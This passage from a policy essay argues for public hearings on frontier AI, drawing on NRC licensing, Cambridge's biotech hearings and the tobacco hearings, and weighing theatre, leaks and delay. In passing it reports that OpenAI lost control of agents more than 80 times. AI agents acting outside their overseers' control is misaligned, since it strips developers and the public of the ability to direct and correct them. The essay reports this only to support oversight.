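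A contested redaction could justify a smaller hearing, without a panel of senators, if someone who has read the missing passage says it would change a reader's conclusion. METR came close to saying so about Anthropic's redactions to its October study. The two sides could argue in public about what kind of information was missing and what harm its release might do, while an official read the passage in private and applied the NRC's balancing test.

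Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, need a hearing in advance because they cannot be reversed. A hearing would be reasonable if the model had crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework, but excessive for the many open models that come nowhere near one. Because the United States does not license AI models, Congress or a state would have to create this kind of hearing.

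The last trigger is a choice about acceptable risk that experts can't settle. Hawley's letter mentioned three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Other researchers think that is far too high, and evidence might narrow the gap. But even if everyone agreed on one in a thousand, whether a company may impose that risk on people who never consented to it would not be a technical question. An AI researcher has no more authority to answer it than a nurse or an engineer in Cambridge did. A citizens' panel would suit the question well, but it would have to be national because the risk extends beyond any one city.

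A public hearing is unnecessary if a published test result or a confidential review would answer the public's question. Coca-Cola's recipe meets none of the conditions for a hearing.

### Theatre, noise, leaks and delay

Many people think hearings are theatre, and the September hearing gave that view some support. The day before, Hawley had published an article promoting his own bill, which would make AI companies liable when they recklessly design agents that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He raised liability repeatedly during the hearing. Mother Jones had already said the investigation looked more like a mild concession to public anger than a path to regulation.

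The tobacco hearings were theatre, and people mostly remember the executives' performance. But the hearings were also useful, because witnesses testified under oath and investigators had found documents to compare with the testimony. A committee that wants more than publicity should get the records first, schedule the hearing after the company's answers are due, and let its lawyers question witnesses at length instead of giving each senator a few minutes.

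Hearings can also favor the loudest speakers and people who can afford to attend. The NRC requires objections to be specific and supported, which keeps out people who only want to make a speech, but also residents who can't pay an expert. A fair version would help those residents with the cost. Cambridge handled this better by letting everyone speak at the council's hearings and then giving the decision to a small board that had plenty of time and no stake in the research.

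Leaks are a risk, particularly in Congress, where members can publish what they receive. Closed sessions and protective orders reduce that risk, and a committee can avoid asking for dangerous details. To find out who knew about a failure and when, senators don't need a model's training code or its instructions for making a virus. Rivals learned nothing about how to build a model from the admission that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

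I expect developers to object most to the delay. They could cite the FDA, which once took about a decade to decide, through formal rulemaking, what percentage of peanut butter had to be peanuts, or Louisiana Energy Services, which spent seven years on its failed application. Frontier developers now release new models every few months or faster, so a hearing that long would outlast the model it was about.

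Some senators also fear that any pause would help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the September hearing. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

Neither senator had to settle that argument before holding a hearing, because an inquiry into a past incident doesn't have to stop anyone from working. Hearings that delay a decision can have deadlines. When Louisiana Energy Services tried again with a plant in New Mexico, opponents contested that application too, but the NRC set a schedule and issued the license in 2006, about two and a half years after the company applied. That would still be far too slow for an AI model. A legislature could instead hold hearings on the danger threshold before any model reaches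 it, then allow only a few weeks to review each model that does before release.
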